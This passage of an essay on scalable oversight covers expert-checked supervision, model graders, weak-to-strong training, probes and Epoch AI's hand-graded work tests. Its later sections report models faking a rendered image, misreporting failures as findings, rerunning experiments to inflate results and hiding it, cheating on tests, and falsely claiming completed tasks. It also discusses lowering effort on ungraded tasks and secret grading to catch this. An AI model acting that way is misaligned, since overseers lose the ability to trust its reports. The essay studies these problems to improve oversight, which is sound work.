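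Another option is to have non-experts supervise a model on tasks that only experts can grade, and then have experts check how well they did. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who talked with a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, re-examined the data and found a less encouraging explanation. On factual questions from MMLU, participants were less likely to be right if they had exchanged more than one message with the model. Some of the benefit may have come from participants answering on their own when they knew the answer and copying the model when they didn't.

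This strategy can work well even when the person has no ability to judge the model. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of a set of yes-or-no questions and guesses the rest, for an expected score of 65%. A model answers 75% correctly, and its mistakes are unrelated to what the person knows. If the person copies the model on every question they can't answer, their expected score rises to 82.5%. But once a model knows everything the person knows, a person who copies it this way scores the same as the model alone.

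Researchers can also withhold known answers from the overseer. Recchia and colleagues asked 192 people questions that were difficult for non-specialists and that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. The participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. Some read its arguments for both possible answers before talking with it, which helped them when the model was wrong but did not help overall. In another experiment, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when they were wrong.

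These experiments used an old model and simple procedures, so better models and procedures may work better. The experiments are useful mainly because the researchers knew the answers and could detect the participants' mistakes. If nobody had known the answers, the participants' growing confidence would have looked like a sign that they were checking successfully.

### Models as graders

A second model can evaluate work when no person can, but it may have the same weaknesses as the model it grades. In *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, describes a 3D design project in which GPT-5.5 faked a rendered image. To notice this, a grader has to open the project and inspect its geometry, which a model that can't reliably operate the software won't do. The Center also cites OpenAI's results on GDPval, a test of professional work, where an automated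 grader agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other.

In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) feed one model's answer to a second model and measure the probability that the second model assigns to the answer's words. They don't ask the second model whether the answer is correct. For example, Llama 3 8B gave 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War. Qwen2.5 7B assigned this answer a low probability, which correctly suggested an error.

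Gorbett and Jana measured how often a signal ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, where 50% is chance. On MMLU, the second model's surprise did so 73% of the time on average, compared with 59% for the first model's own uncertainty. This is useful for deciding which answers to check first, but it misses wrong answers that both models rate as likely, and language models tend to make the same mistakes. Measuring how well the signal works also required answer keys, so its accuracy on uncheckable questions is unknown.

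### Breaking a task into checkable parts

Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people supervise AI on work they can't reliably judge unaided. Many of these methods break a task into smaller parts. In debate, for instance, two AI systems argue about an answer until the dispute narrows to a single point that a human judge can evaluate.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that breaking a safety assessment of an AI system into smaller parts may still leave difficult judgements, such as how relevant an experiment on one model is to another. Doing so would still help if each part were easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question whether this is true for alignment research.

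The other obstacle is combining the parts. Suppose ten studies each conclude that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But suppose they all rely on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and they would all be wrong if it were. Then the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 5%. AI-generated studies are especially likely to have such hidden dependencies, because the agents that produce them may share parameters and training data. An overseer could ask an agent to select a few key studies, but would then have to trust its selection.

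These arguments are theoretical. Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how often AI-generated research contains undetected errors or compare that rate with the rate in human research. They point out that human research has the same problems, and that science has usually corrected its mistakes through later experiments. They doubt that this will work for alignment because a developer could deploy a dangerous system before anyone discovers the mistake.

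### Weak supervisors

There is also evidence that a model can do better than the people or models supervising it. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an OpenAI study, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a weak model to label examples and trained a stronger model on those labels. The weak model represented people supervising an AI system more capable than themselves. Like Hase and colleagues, they measured the share of a gap recovered. If the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 72% after training on the weak model's labels and 80% after training on correct ones, the strong model has recovered 12 of the 20 points, or 60% of the gap.

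Strong models consistently outperformed their weak supervisors. In one example, GPT-4 learned language tasks from the labels of a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2. It came close to the level of GPT-3.5 when the training method reinforced its own confident answers. Ordinary training on the weak labels recovered much less of GPT-4's ability.

A strong model can outperform its supervisor if the supervisor's mistakes follow no pattern. Suppose 80% of the labels are correct and the errors are random. The simplest rule that fits the labels is then the correct one, and a model that learns it can score 100%. But if the supervisor always gets one type of question wrong, the model can learn those errors as well and score 80%. Burns and colleagues warned that future models might imitate human errors more easily than the strong models in their experiments imitated weak supervisors' errors. This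 is a serious concern for tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed.

Later theory gives reasons for both hope and caution. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a strong model improves on its weak teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. It also finds that the weak teacher's quality limits the strong model's performance, and that a strong model trained for too long can overfit to the teacher's labels. According to Bowkis and colleagues, AI agents were doing research by 2026 to increase the share of the performance gap recovered.

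Sun and colleagues trained evaluators on easy mathematics and used them to help select answers to hard problems. They described this as an alternative to weak-to-strong training, which uses unreliable labels on the hard tasks themselves. They assumed that people can provide reliable labels for easy tasks but none for hard ones. Either approach could help train a model on work that people can't judge, but both groups of researchers graded the answers to hard tasks to find out how well their approach worked.

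### Probes trained on easy examples

Another line of research tries to read the correct answer from a model's internal activity instead of its output. A probe is a simple classifier that takes this activity as input and predicts, for example, whether a statement is true.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They tested whether probes could still find the correct answer when a model gave a wrong one, measuring how well each probe separated true from false statements. On this measure, the best method recovered 89% of the gap between the models' truthful and untruthful answers, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe.

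This is encouraging because people could train such a probe on easy questions that they can answer themselves. But the models in this experiment represented the correct answers internally and had learned to give wrong ones in certain contexts. A probe can't find an answer that the model doesn't represent. A probe trained on easy questions might also detect what people would believe instead of what is true, since the two are nearly always the same on those questions. Researchers can rule this out only by testing the probe on questions that people get wrong but whose correct answers are known. Bowkis and colleagues count probes among the indirect measures of alignment whose relevance someone still has to judge.

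### Real work at Epoch AI

A high score on easily graded tests can poorly predict performance even on work that people can grade by hand. Since October 2026, Epoch AI has tested models on tasks its staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Employees grade the results against a list of requirements they would apply to a colleague's work. A score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

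*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leaders in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. Models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. They may also have met mainly the easier requirements. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing, which a reader who saw only the conclusion could easily have believed.

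Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tested six newer models in November, and that none met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but Fable averaged 82% on the hand-graded work and Astra averaged 65%.

The difference is large but uncertain. The October test had 11 tasks. If the November test had a similar number and the gap between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average gap would have a standard error of about 7.5 points. A true gap of only a few points would then be possible, though a tie would be unlikely. With a standard deviation of 35 points, even a tie would be plausible.

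The gap could reflect a real difference in abilities that the index combines into one number. Much of the work in this test resembles the agentic tasks behind the "Claudiness" component, so a second number for agentic ability might predict the results better than the index alone.

Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason not to let them grade their own work. Epoch AI found the 17-point gap only because its staff could recognise good work and spent time grading it. If nobody could have graded the task, the tie on the index would have been the best available evidence.

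### Ability, honesty and effort

Even a perfect correlation between ability on checkable and uncheckable tasks would not show that a model tries equally hard on both or reports its results honestly. An ability estimate describes what a model achieves under test conditions. If every test is graded and every model tries its hardest, effort doesn't vary in the data, so factor analysis can't detect it. A model could try less hard when it expects no grading, and its test scores would not show this.

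Epoch AI's research test shows that a model can be capable without being honest. Both models reran nearly identical experiments so that random variation would make their methods look better, and their transcripts show awareness that this would inflate the results. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns briefly, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which had achieved more, did not mention them. Owen and Bye aren't sure how far this was deliberate cheating, but people had to check every result. *AISN #76*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, reports that METR caught Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment.

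Bowkis and colleagues argue that such conduct gets worse as tasks get harder. Their most extreme examples come from coding tasks that are impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely said that it had completed the task. These results show that a model may report success on a task it can't complete. They don't show how conduct changes with difficulty, which would require the same measurements on solvable tasks. They also don't show which model is more honest, because the two figures come from different developers' tests and measure different things.

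The same tendency makes a model's reports of success less reliable when tasks are harder. Suppose a model solves every task within its ability and says so, and falsely reports success on 29% of the others. If 80% of the tasks are within its ability, 93% of its reported successes are real. If only 20% are, it reports success on 43% of the tasks, and only 46% of those successes are real. A grader would catch the false reports on checkable tasks, but on uncheckable ones an overseer would see only the 43% figure and couldn't tell that more than half of the reports were false.

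Overseers can test honesty and effort separately from ability by secretly grading some tasks that look ungraded to the model. If they check 59 randomly chosen reports of success and find none false, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such reports are false. This works only if the model can't distinguish the tasks they will check from the rest, and only for tasks that somebody can grade, even if grading takes time or money.
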